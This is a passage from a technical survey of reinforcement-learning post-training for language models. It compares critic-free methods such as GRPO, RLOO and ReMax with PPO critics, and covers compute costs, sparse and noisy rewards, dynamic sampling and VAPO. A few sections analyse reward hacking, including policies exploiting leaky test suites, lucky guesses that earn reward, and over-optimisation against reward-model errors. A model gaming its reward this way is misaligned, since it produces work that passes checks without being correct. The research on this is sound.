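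Two details further favour critic-free methods. Wei and colleagues' count of GPU-hours omits GRPO's training pass for groups with identical rewards, because these groups don't contribute to the gradient. PPO also repeats the critic's training pass each time it reuses a batch. In the GPT-2 test, PPO trained on each batch four times, and ReMax reached a comparable reward 2.2 times as fast.

For a fixed number of responses, the time a critic adds depends on s, the fraction of a critic-free step spent on generation. A critic repeats the training part, so it lengthens the step by a fraction 1 − s. ReMax's greedy response repeats the generation part, so it lengthens the step by s. If generation takes 30% of the step, the critic adds 70% to the step time and the greedy response adds 30%. If generation takes 90%, the critic adds 10% and the greedy response adds 90%.

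### Generation's growing share

Early RLHF responses were short. In the ReMax experiments on Llama 2, responses had at most 256 tokens, and generation took only 16% of PPO's combined generation and training time. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per response, and generation now usually takes up most of the time in each step.

Several groups have published detailed timings. Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, measured three production workloads at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed GRPO at Nvidia. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives times for two stages of reinforcement learning on the same models.

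| Source | Model | Generation | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% | 14% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | 31% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | 87% | 10% |
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 72% | 17% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, first stage | 8 billion parameters | 37% | 22% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, first stage | 30 billion parameters | 23% | 41% |

In the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, where the models wrote longer reasoning, generation's share rose to 81% for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. This is the clearest evidence that longer outputs increase generation's share, because the models stayed the same.

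Other measurements fall in a similar range. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% of computing resources when responses can be up to 16,000 tokens long. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures from about 70% to over 90%, but its own measurements are lower, at 49% for production-style responses and 58% for longer reasoning.

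Longer responses take more time both to generate and to train on, so length alone does not fully explain the shift. Training can process all the tokens of a response at once, but generation has to produce them one after another, so a few very long responses can delay a whole step. In one step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *EfficientRollout* found that 99% of the responses finished within 30 seconds and the last one took about 123. Long responses also need more memory during generation, up to tens of gigabytes each according to Qin and colleagues, which limits how many a GPU can generate at the same time.

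In Iso and colleagues' workload, one step took 185 seconds, including 134 for generation and 31 for training. A critic as large as the policy would add about 31 seconds of training. It would also need a separate pass to make its predictions, which might take the same 18 seconds that the policy needs to recompute its token probabilities, so the step would be about 27% longer in total. ReMax replaces the critic with an extra greedy response for every sampled one, which would make the step about 72% longer, assuming that generation time doubles. ReMax's approach is therefore no longer a good way to save time.

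Group methods avoid this problem because they also train on the extra responses. The error formula for RLOO showed that even a perfect prediction of each prompt's expected reward reduces the error only about as much as one extra response per prompt. Adding a response to a group of eight makes the step about 12% longer. Repeating the training pass for a critic would add 10%, 14% and 31% to the step time in the three workloads of Qin and colleagues. A critic that only predicts each prompt's average reward would therefore rarely be worth training, even if its predictions were perfect. To be worth training, it would have to judge individual tokens well.

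The critic's share can also be larger than these estimates. In *Unlocking the Critic*, freezing the critic cut the time per step by 28%, from 582 to 421 seconds, even though the frozen critic still made predictions.

Some systems generate and train at the same time on different GPUs, which removes much of the wait for generation. Iso and colleagues tested such a setup with 12 computers for generation and four for training, and generation held up training for only about 10 seconds of a 75-second step. A critic would slow this step considerably unless it got its own GPUs. Adding four computers for the critic would roughly double the training capacity and increase the total hardware by 25%.

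### PS-PPO: training on part of each response

Prefix-Sampling PPO (PS-PPO) reduces the compute needed for the training pass of critic-free methods. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) start from the observation that the beginning of a response often determines whether it will succeed. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve competition problems, cut each solution off partway, and had the model complete it 32 times. When correct solutions were cut at the halfway point, 83% of them led to success in at least 80% of the completions. When they were cut at three quarters of their length, 93% did.

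Despite its name, PS-PPO has no critic. It generates full responses and computes their advantages from the group, as GRPO does, but trains on only the first part of each:

1. For each prompt, the algorithm sets a probability ξₜ of keeping the t-th token. The probabilities never increase from one token to the next.
2. It draws a random cutoff for each response, so that token t falls before the cutoff with probability ξₜ.
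3. It runs the training pass on the tokens up to the cutoff and multiplies each token's gradient by 1/ξₜ.

Suppose a response has 400 tokens, and the algorithm keeps only the first 100 with probability 3/4 and all 400 with probability 1/4. The first 100 tokens always have a weight of 1. The other 300 have a weight of 4 when the algorithm keeps them, so their average weight is also 1. Training processes an average of 175 tokens instead of 400, and the expected update is the same as for the full response. Skipping later tokens does not change the probabilities of earlier ones, because a language model's probability for a token depends only on the text before it.

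Always cutting responses at the same point would save as much time, but it would bias the update because the later tokens would never contribute. Other methods ignore selected tokens in the loss but still process the whole response, so they save little computation.

The random cutoff adds variance because rarely kept tokens have large weights. To limit this, Hwang and Kim choose the probabilities that minimise

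Σ wₜ/ξₜ , subject to Σ ξₜ = B

where wₜ is the average squared size of token t's gradient contribution and B is the average number of tokens to train on. Ignoring the limits on the probabilities, the solution makes ξₜ proportional to √wₜ. The algorithm then averages over neighbouring positions wherever the probabilities would otherwise increase. Computing wₜ exactly would require the full training pass that the method is meant to avoid. PS-PPO therefore estimates it from the model's output layer and from how uncertain the reward still is at that point. A poor estimate makes the update noisier but does not bias it.

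Hwang and Kim trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using PS-PPO with eight responses per prompt, a limit of 1,024 tokens and a B of 128. The training part of a step took 1.77 seconds, 33–45% less than the 2.66 seconds for S-GRPO, a method that trains on selected tokens, and the 3.23 for DAPO. Peak memory was 15–17% lower than for methods that train on full responses, because shorter sequences need fewer activations. The time saving grew at a limit of 4,096 tokens, where PS-PPO took 2.39 seconds and DAPO 7.78. Their average accuracy on three benchmarks was 42.1% and 42.2%, respectively.

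These times leave out generation, which PS-PPO does not speed up. If training takes 30% of a step, making it 3.3 times as fast shortens the whole step by about 21%. If training takes 10%, as in the Kimi-K2 workload, the reduction is only 7%.

A smaller B saves more time but eventually hurts learning. Reducing B to 64 tokens lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 37.9% to 34.0%, while 256 or 512 tokens brought no improvement over 128. Small groups also hurt learning, because the algorithm estimates the remaining uncertainty by comparing successful and unsuccessful responses to the same prompt. With two responses per prompt, accuracy was 34.2%.

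The savings were larger in tests with learned reward models, on helpful dialogue and positive film reviews. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training took 4.4 hours in total with PS-PPO and 11.3 with DAPO, and peak memory was 46 GB instead of 78. But PS-PPO's average reward was lower, at 7.85 against 8.13, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar gap. Each figure averages three runs, and the reward gaps are several times the reported variation between runs. PS-PPO still achieved higher reward than GRPO on both models, so its shorter training pass does not always mean a worse policy.

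## Sparse, deterministic and noisy rewards

Reasoning runs spend most of their time generating responses, but many never affect the policy. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, GRPO and RLOO give each of them an advantage of zero. How often this happens depends on the kind of reward. Three properties of rewards are easy to confuse. A reward is terminal if it arrives only after the last token, sparse if it is zero for almost every response, and deterministic if the same response to the same prompt always gets the same score.

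| Reward | Terminal? | Sparse? | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a frozen reward model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer check, on problems the policy often solves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer check, on problems it almost never solves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict that a language model samples at random | Yes | No | No |
| Separate score for each step of a solution | No | No | Usually |

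Critic-free methods compare whole responses, so a reward given only at the end of a response does them little harm. They can fail to learn, however, if the reward is sparse, meaning that few responses earn any. A deterministic reward always gives the same score to the same prompt and response, but that score can be inaccurate. Deterministic transitions, where the current text and the chosen token fix the next state, are a separate property, and they weaken the case for a critic.

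### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and earns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. It samples the G responses independently, so all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. In every other case the group is mixed:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
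|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | >99% | >99% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% | >99% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

For very hard prompts, larger groups help less than they appear to in the table. At a success rate of 1%, 512 responses contain about five correct ones, however they are grouped. Dividing them into 64 groups of eight gives about five mixed groups, and dividing them into eight groups of 64 gives about four. A larger group makes a given prompt more likely to provide a learning signal, but doesn't produce more successes for the same compute.

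Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, measured the share of mixed groups while training two Qwen3 models with eight responses per prompt. On mathematics, 46% of groups were mixed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On logic puzzles, the shares were 37% and 43%. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that on a task with very sparse rewards, every response failed in about 90% of groups at the start of training.

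The average success rate predicts these shares poorly. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an average of 32.5% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GSM8K. If every prompt had that success rate, 44% of pairs would be mixed. The measured share was 10%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved another 22.5%.

Mixed groups also differ in how much they contribute. If k of the G responses are correct, GRPO's update for the prompt, before clipping and division by length, is

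( √(k(G−k)) / G ) · ( average gradient of correct responses − average gradient of wrong ones )

where each gradient is that of a response's log-probability. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that the first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of eight, it is 0.33 with one success and 0.5 with four. RLOO's factor is k(G−k)/(G(G−1)), which gives 0.125 and 0.29, so RLOO gives relatively less weight to the group with a single success.

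### When every response fails

The estimators behave differently when none of the sampled responses to a prompt is correct:

| Method | Advantage of each failed response |
|---|---|
| RLOO and GRPO | 0 |
| ReMax | 0 if the greedy response also fails, −1 if it succeeds |
| REINFORCE++, one response | −0.82, if 40% of the batch is correct |
| Fixed baseline of 0.5 | −0.5 |

ReMax gets a signal only if the sampled and greedy responses receive different rewards. On a prompt with a 1% success rate where the greedy response fails, this happens 1% of the time. Two sampled responses would receive different rewards about 2% of the time, so RLOO again makes better use of two responses per prompt.

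It may seem wasteful to ignore failures, but on a hard prompt they have little to teach. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over correct responses only, is ∇p/p. Averaged over wrong responses only, it is −∇p/(1−p). With a constant baseline b, the two kinds of response therefore contribute

correct: p · (1−b) · ∇p/p = (1−b) ∇p

wrong: (1−p) · (−b) · ( −∇p/(1−p) ) = b ∇p

The expected gradient is ∇p whatever the baseline b, and a fraction b of it comes from failures. That fraction is 1% if b is the true success rate of 1%, but 40% if b is the batch mean of 40%.

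The larger share comes with more noise. At a success rate of 1%, the average squared advantage is 0.01 with the exact baseline and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5. Making a failed response less likely also mostly shifts probability to the many other wrong answers. If the policy cannot solve the prompt at all, ∇p is zero and these updates are entirely noise.

This supports the view in *Beyond Variance* (2026) that groups with equal rewards can be frequent without being harmful, because the algorithm just skips an update. But they still take time to generate, and they may still affect training if the loss includes a KL penalty, which applies to them as well. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO runs with such a penalty and several passes over each batch did substantially worse when the loss left out these groups, probably because the groups had helped pull the policy back towards the version that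 generated the batch.

### When the policy stops varying

Groups can also lose their signal when the policy becomes nearly deterministic. If one response has a 99% probability, all eight responses in a group are identical about 92% of the time. A deterministic reward gives identical responses the same score, and rescoring them doesn't change it.

Random scoring would give identical responses different rewards, but their contributions to the update would still cancel exactly, because the responses have identical gradients and the group's advantages add up to zero. A baseline from outside the group would not solve the problem either. The gradient on a chosen token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is 1−π, where π is the token's probability. When π is 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, so the update is tiny whatever the advantage.

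The learning signal can disappear even when responses differ. An answer check gives zero reward to each of eight different derivations of the same wrong answer. A reward model would score them slightly differently, but the differences may be noise.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, saw this loss of variety in their first PPO and GRPO runs. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell quickly, and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. They attribute this to the upper clipping limit, which was set at 1.2 times a token's previous probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to 1 without reaching it. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher and increased accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities,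 also makes responses more varied, but both methods have to be applied before the alternatives become too rare to sample.

### Dynamic sampling

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draws more prompts until the batch is full. In the published runs, a full batch had 512 prompts with 16 responses each. Adding dynamic sampling to the other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any single component. However, the benchmark has only 30 problems. Yu and colleagues also added the components in a fixed order, so the gain might have been different without the earlier changes.

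The method has to generate more responses. If half of all groups are mixed, filling a batch takes twice as many. If generation normally takes 70% of a step's time, and that time is proportional to the number of responses, the step would take 1.7 times as long. Yu and colleagues report little effect on total training time, because the slowest responses determine how long generation takes and the policy needs fewer steps. Xu and Ding warn that published step counts usually leave out discarded batches, and that the number of sampling steps can be, for example, five times as high. The claim that DAPO beat an earlier DeepSeek model with half the training steps refers to gradient updates, so it doesn't show that DAPO generated fewer responses.

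Some versions sample the same prompt again instead of moving on to another. If they draw one response at a time until both outcomes have appeared, the expected number of responses is

1/p + 1/(1−p) − 1

which is about 10 at a success rate of 10% and 100 at 1%. Ellison and colleagues redrew whole groups, up to a limit. Over three runs per method, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 38.5% for the smaller model and from 48.1% to 48.7% for the larger one. These gains are far below DAPO's 8 points.

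*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75. The paper argues that the filter can remove all the correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. This doesn't match DAPO's rule, which keeps or discards whole groups, and every group it keeps contains a correct response. The result may still be real, but its cause is unclear.

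An option that uses less compute is to drop groups whose responses all receive the same reward, without replacing them. The responses must still be generated, but the training pass skips them. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), this shortened the training phase by 32%.

### More responses or better prompts

Giving every prompt a larger group wastes responses on prompts that don't need them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) samples more responses for harder prompts, which DAPO usually discards because its group size is fixed. AR3PO, the method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025), samples in stages and stops once a correct response appears. If none does, it replaces one of the incorrect responses with an earlier correct response to the same prompt, when one is available. That response comes from an older policy, so the update is no longer a plain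 policy gradient.

Another approach is to choose prompts that are likely to produce mixed groups. Ellison and colleagues' method, Aperture, trains a copy of the policy on 512 prompts. The original and the copy then each write four responses to every prompt in the full set. A prompt scores high if the copy is much less likely than the original to get every response in a group wrong, and if the copy's groups would still be mixed. With groups of eight, a prompt whose success rate rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.41, while one that rises from 55% to 92% scores only 0.001.

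Aperture increased the share of mixed groups from 46% to 61% for the smaller model and from 53% to 67% for the larger one. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.8 and 1.6 points, more than with dynamic sampling, and combining the two methods added about another half point. The preparation used 14.7% as many responses as the main run. Accuracy rose little compared with the share of mixed groups, which fits the calculation above, since groups with equal rewards would have contributed little anyway.

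Training on the hardest prompts can also make a model worse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training on the easy and medium problems gave better results than training on all of them. When each run trained on a single problem, easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems, while some of the hard ones pushed it below the untrained model's.

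Lucky answers seem to be the cause. In one example, the model answered a geometry question with the correct number and no reasoning. Suppose a policy guesses the right answer in 0.5% of its responses. If it solves half of its problems properly, guesses make up about 1% of its rewarded responses. If it solves only 0.5% of them properly, guesses make up half. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of eight an advantage of 2.65, whether or not it was a guess.

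The problem can also be in the reward program. When the reward stays at zero, Verma advises checking whether rewards vary within groups and whether the answer-extraction code works, before changing the algorithm.

### Learning from groups that fail

Nie and colleagues replace the group average with a fixed baseline, so that correct responses get +1 and wrong ones get −1. They prove that the average update from all-fail groups raises the probability that at least one of G responses succeeds. In their main test, they train Qwen3.5 on GSM8K for 200 steps. The comparison method, which they call Dr. GRPO, divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

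| Responses per prompt | Group average | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The model scored 25.5% before training, so with groups of four the group average hardly helped. In about 69% of the groups in one logged run, all four responses received the same reward. That run used only four groups per step, or 3,200 responses, so its 48-point gain suggests that the model could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to produce an answer that the checker accepted. Making failed responses less likely works well when they all share the same fault. It would probably help much less on problems that the model cannot solve.

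The result for groups of eight is the better guide to normal training. In that setting, the fixed baseline scored 4 points higher than the group average, and each of its five runs beat all seven runs that used the group average. Nie and colleagues did not compare the fixed baseline with dynamic sampling.

Several methods bring in information from outside the reward instead:

- *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adds attempts in which the policy sees part of a worked explanation. If this raises the success rate from 1% to 20%, eight guided attempts include a correct one 83% of the time, compared with 8% for eight ordinary attempts.
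- *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) trains the policy to imitate correct solutions from a stronger model, but only on prompts where every response failed.
- *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares the model's internal activations on correct and wrong responses before training. It then ranks failed responses by how closely their activations resemble those of correct ones.
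- RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes, computes advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

Guidance and imitation need worked solutions or a stronger model. The other two methods don't, but they replace the reward with a guess about which failed attempts are better, and the policy may learn to score well on this guess without solving the problem.

### Is the group baseline biased?

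In January 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argued that group methods systematically misjudge hard and easy prompts. Their theorem covers mixed groups only. The average success rate over all groups is p, and all-correct groups account for p^G of it, so the average baseline in a mixed group is

( p − p^G ) / P(mixed)

For a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, the average baseline in mixed groups is 0.01/0.077, or about 0.13. A mixed group contains at least one success, so its baseline is at least 0.125. A correct response gets an average advantage of about 0.87 instead of the true 0.99. On easy prompts the error is reversed, and wrong responses receive too small a penalty.

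But in 92% of the groups for that prompt, every response fails and the baseline is zero, slightly below the true value. The average over all groups is 0.077 × 0.13 + 0.923 × 0 = 0.01, which equals the success rate. The current version of the paper states that the baseline is unbiased over all groups. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) repeats the claim about hard and easy prompts without this condition.

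The error doesn't turn the update in a wrong direction either. Groups with equal rewards contribute nothing, so the expected update from a prompt's mixed groups is its expected update over all groups, divided by P(mixed). Only the size changes, and whether that matters depends on what the algorithm does with the other groups. The table shows the factor by which each choice multiplies a prompt's expected update, for groups of eight and a training set in which half of all groups are mixed:

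| Groups with equal rewards | Success rate 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Make way for other prompts, as in DAPO | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Make way for a new group for the same prompt | 1.01 | 1.76 | 12.9 |

In DAPO, a hard prompt enters the batch less often but has a larger expected update when it does, and the two effects cancel. Dynamic sampling therefore acts like a higher learning rate with less noise. Discarding groups changes the balance between prompts only if the algorithm keeps sampling the same prompt until its group is mixed, which gives hard prompts too much weight. The conditional error also matters if an algorithm uses mixed groups to estimate a prompt's difficulty, because it will overestimate the success rate on hard prompts.

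Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make a related argument against dynamic sampling. At a success rate of 10% and with groups of eight, dynamic sampling raises the average penalty per wrong response by a factor of 1.92 and leaves the average advantage per correct response almost unchanged. But discarding all-fail groups also removes many wrong responses from the batch, so the total penalty on wrong responses grows by a smaller factor, 1.76. The total advantage of correct responses grows by the same factor because the advantages in each group sum to zero.

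Both papers propose giving more weight to correct responses on hard prompts. Gan and colleagues double the advantage of a correct response if fewer than half of its group succeeded. On two Qwen3 models, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5 points higher than with the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. Yang and colleagues' method, HA-DW, compares a group's success rate with a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. If that estimate is 50% and one response in eight succeeds, HA-DW multiplies the correct response's advantage by about 1.45 and the others' by 0.69, apart from a constant scaling factor. HA-DW improved average mathematics accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms.

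These gains do not confirm the bias. HA-DW helped GRPO, which keeps all its groups, about as much as it helped DAPO. A simpler explanation is that both methods give hard prompts more weight. At a success rate of 10%, correct responses supply about 90% of a prompt's expected gradient, so doubling their advantages nearly doubles the prompt's weight. The extra weight may be a good choice for prompts that the policy sometimes solves, even though the hardest prompts are risky to train on.

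### Noise in the reward

Scores from a reward model seldom tie, so nearly every group contains some variation, but that variation may be noise. As the RLOO noise test showed, independent random errors make updates less precise without changing their average direction.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies reward noise when the responses in a group differ little in quality. If the random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 2, then 98% of the variance in the scores reflects quality. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.1, 90% of the variance is error. GRPO gives both groups equally large advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly proves that the noise in GRPO's gradient grows in inverse proportion to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

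*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when training with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

Programs that check answers also make mistakes. If a checker accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, the expected reward is

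0.9p + 0.2(1−p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

and its gradient is 0.7∇p, which is smaller than ∇p but has the same direction. In general, the factor is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that GRPO keeps improving in this model as long as the factor is positive, and gets worse if it is negative. With the same checker and a success rate of 1%, false positives would raise the share of mixed groups of eight from 8% to 84%, but only 4% of the rewarded responses would be correct. A high share of mixed groups is therefore no proof of a useful signal.

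*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates and corrects the rewards for them. On programming problems, with a reward model's scores converted to pass or fail, accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for one small model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another. One would expect small gains, because if the error rates are the same for every prompt, any unbiased correction multiplies all the reward differences within groups by the same constant, which works like a higher learning rate.

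These calculations treat errors as random, but a deterministic checker makes the same mistake every time. If a test suite misses a certain bug, the policy can learn to write programs with that bug, since they all pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with real test suites with such gaps. Programs that passed despite being wrong did not become more common on average. Yet nearly half of the reward given because of the gaps went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks identifiable in advance.

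### Over-optimisation

The reward model's consistent errors also drive over-optimisation, which probably caused the decline in the longest ReMax runs on Mistral. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the true quality of the responses typically improves at first and then falls. A critic does not prevent this, because it learns to predict the reward model's scores, including their errors.

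Two proposals account for the reward model's uncertainty instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that GRPO encourages exploitation of the reward model because it standardises unreliable scores just like reliable ones. It reports less exploitation on three preference datasets when training takes the uncertainty into account. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would reverse the sign of a response's advantage. If a tiny change is enough, it is unclear whether the response should become more or less likely. The calculation is exact and takes little compute for Dr. GRPO, but it is only approximate for GRPO, which divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the scores in the group.

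### Rewarding the best of a bad group

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, which graded scores create. Suppose a judge scores responses from −2 to 2, where negative scores mean failure, and a group receives −1, −2, −2 and −2. The average is −1.75, so the first response gets an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, even though it failed.

CoRPO raises the baseline to a minimum standard of correctness if the group average falls below it:

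b = max( minimum score for a correct response, group average )

With a minimum of 0, the four advantages are −1, −2, −2 and −2, so all four failures become less likely. Once the group average exceeds the minimum, CoRPO uses the same baseline as GRPO. Garg and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to judge pairs of solutions. Models trained on programming tasks did better on mathematics with CoRPO than with GRPO, and so did models trained on mathematics when tested on programming.

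Rewarding the better failure is consistent with the estimator's objective, because moving from −2 to −1 raises the policy's expected reward. A partly correct answer can also be a step towards a correct one. Rewarding better failures becomes a problem if the judge cannot rank them reliably, or if their scores measure something other than progress. CoRPO also introduces some bias, because a response's own reward helps determine which of the two baselines applies.

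The method needs a threshold score that separates success from failure. A reward model trained on comparisons does not provide one, because its zero point is arbitrary and typical scores differ from prompt to prompt. If a prompt asks for an apology to a professor, for example, the threshold would have to come from elsewhere, such as the score of an acceptable human-written answer to the same prompt.

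## Long responses and the case for keeping a critic

Most critic-free methods give every token in a response the same advantage, which matters more as responses get longer. In a mathematical solution of several thousand tokens, the step that solved the problem gets the same credit as a detour that nearly led to a wrong answer. In a survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that critic-free methods dominate current practice and that nearly all methods assign credit from the final reward alone.

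Suppose a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and one of its successful solutions has four steps:

| Step | Chance of success, before and after | True advantage | Whole-response advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 20%, 20% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Finds the key idea | 20%, 90% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 90%, 50% | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Notices the slip and corrects it | 50%, 100% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

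The update pushes up the slip as hard as the key idea. Over many responses this evens out, at the price of extra noise.

Real solutions are at least as uneven. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) measured how often a policy solved competition problems when it continued from the points before and after each step of a solution. Most steps changed the success rate little or not at all.

### How noise grows with length

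For a response of L tokens, the plain REINFORCE estimate ĝ is the reward times the sum of L token gradients. Given the text before it, each token's gradient averages to zero, so the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. The average squared length of their sum is then the sum of their average squared lengths. If C is an upper limit on that average for a single token, the sum is at most C·L. A reward between 0 and 1 can only shrink it, which gives

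variance of ĝ ≤ C·L

What matters for training is the noise scale, the variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Wei and colleagues point out that this too can grow in proportion to length, provided the true gradient doesn't shrink. A response ten times as long could then need a batch ten times as large for an equally reliable update. (If a reward arrived at every step and the total grew with length, the bound would grow with L³.)

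This upper limit applies to plain REINFORCE and doesn't cover GRPO's group baseline, so Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a jointed "cheetah" run. Lengthening the episodes from 5 to 200 actions, a factor of 40, raised the noise scale 41-fold for the pendulum and 28-fold for the cheetah. In both tasks, the noise scale rose by a larger factor between 5 and 25 actions than between 25 and 200.

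### What PPO's critic learns

A critic could remove much of this noise by giving each token its own advantage, but only if its predictions are accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a critic they had trained with PPO alongside a 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH, comparing its predictions with success rates estimated from 256 continuations at each step. The critic's accuracy started low, and even late in training only about 65% of its predictions fell within 0.05 of these estimates. For most of the run, it picked the best of five possible next steps hardly more often than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, where the text is most varied, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised typical openings.

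By the usual measure this critic looked well trained. Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the spread of the rewards:

EV = 1 − Var(r − V) / Var(r)

The critics in these experiments scored between 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting a constant and 1 is perfect. A critic can score that high by predicting which problems are easy, and the average reward of a group of responses to the same problem provides that information without training a critic.

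*Unlocking the Critic* separately measures how well a critic trained over 800 PPO steps judges problem difficulty and how well it judges reasoning. Across problems, the critic needed only 256 tokens to value a response that ended up correct above one that ended up wrong about 96% of the time. When both responses answered the same problem, its accuracy was near chance early in the response and reached 84% after 4,096 tokens. A critic can therefore learn to judge reasoning, but this one needed about 560,000 checked responses to do so. Its explained variance started at −32, where a constant prediction would score 0.

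The critic also gave lower values to longer responses, even when the problem and outcome were the same. This error only adds noise when λ = 1, but with a smaller λ it could bias the policy against continuing to reason, because each further token would seem to lower the expected reward.

### VAPO: pretraining and λ = 1 targets

Ordinary PPO failed when Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, applied it to long reasoning at ByteDance. The policy, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, stopped reasoning and answered directly, and it scored only 5% on AIME 2024. VAPO repairs the critic in three ways:

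- **Pretraining.** The critic learns from the responses of a fixed policy for 50 steps before the policy starts to change. Critics often start as copies of the reward model, which has learned to score finished text and tends to give unfinished text low values. Its predictions then rise as a response gets longer, which makes the tokens look better than they are.
- **λ = 1 for the critic's targets.** The critic learns to predict the final reward itself. With λ = 0.95, its targets consist almost entirely of its own later predictions when the response is long.
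- **A λ for the policy that depends on length.** VAPO computes the policy's advantages with λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where α is 0.05.

This λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In both cases, a token's advantage mostly reflects how the critic's predictions change over roughly the next 5% of the response. The final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage is only about e^(−1/α), or two parts in a billion. The policy therefore still depends heavily on the critic, so the first two repairs are essential.

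The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 with one component removed at a time:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60% |
| Without groups of 16 responses per prompt | 55% |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Without equal weight for all tokens | 53% |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 46% |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45% |
| Without λ = 1 targets | 33% |
| Without pretraining | 11% |
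| DAPO | 50% |
| GRPO | 47% |

VAPO scored 10 points higher than DAPO and matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates. But when any one of its three critic repairs was removed, VAPO scored lower than DAPO, which has no critic.

VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO reflects more than the critic. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, which DAPO does not, and without this its lead shrinks to 4 points. The GRPO and DAPO figures come from earlier reports. AIME has only 30 problems, although three VAPO runs all peaked at 60–61%. VAPO also did better with a group of responses per prompt than with one, so groups were still useful with a critic.

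### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi and colleagues looked for the causes of instability one at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, where a sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100%. PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, even with λ = 1. Their recipe, BPCO, makes five recommendations:

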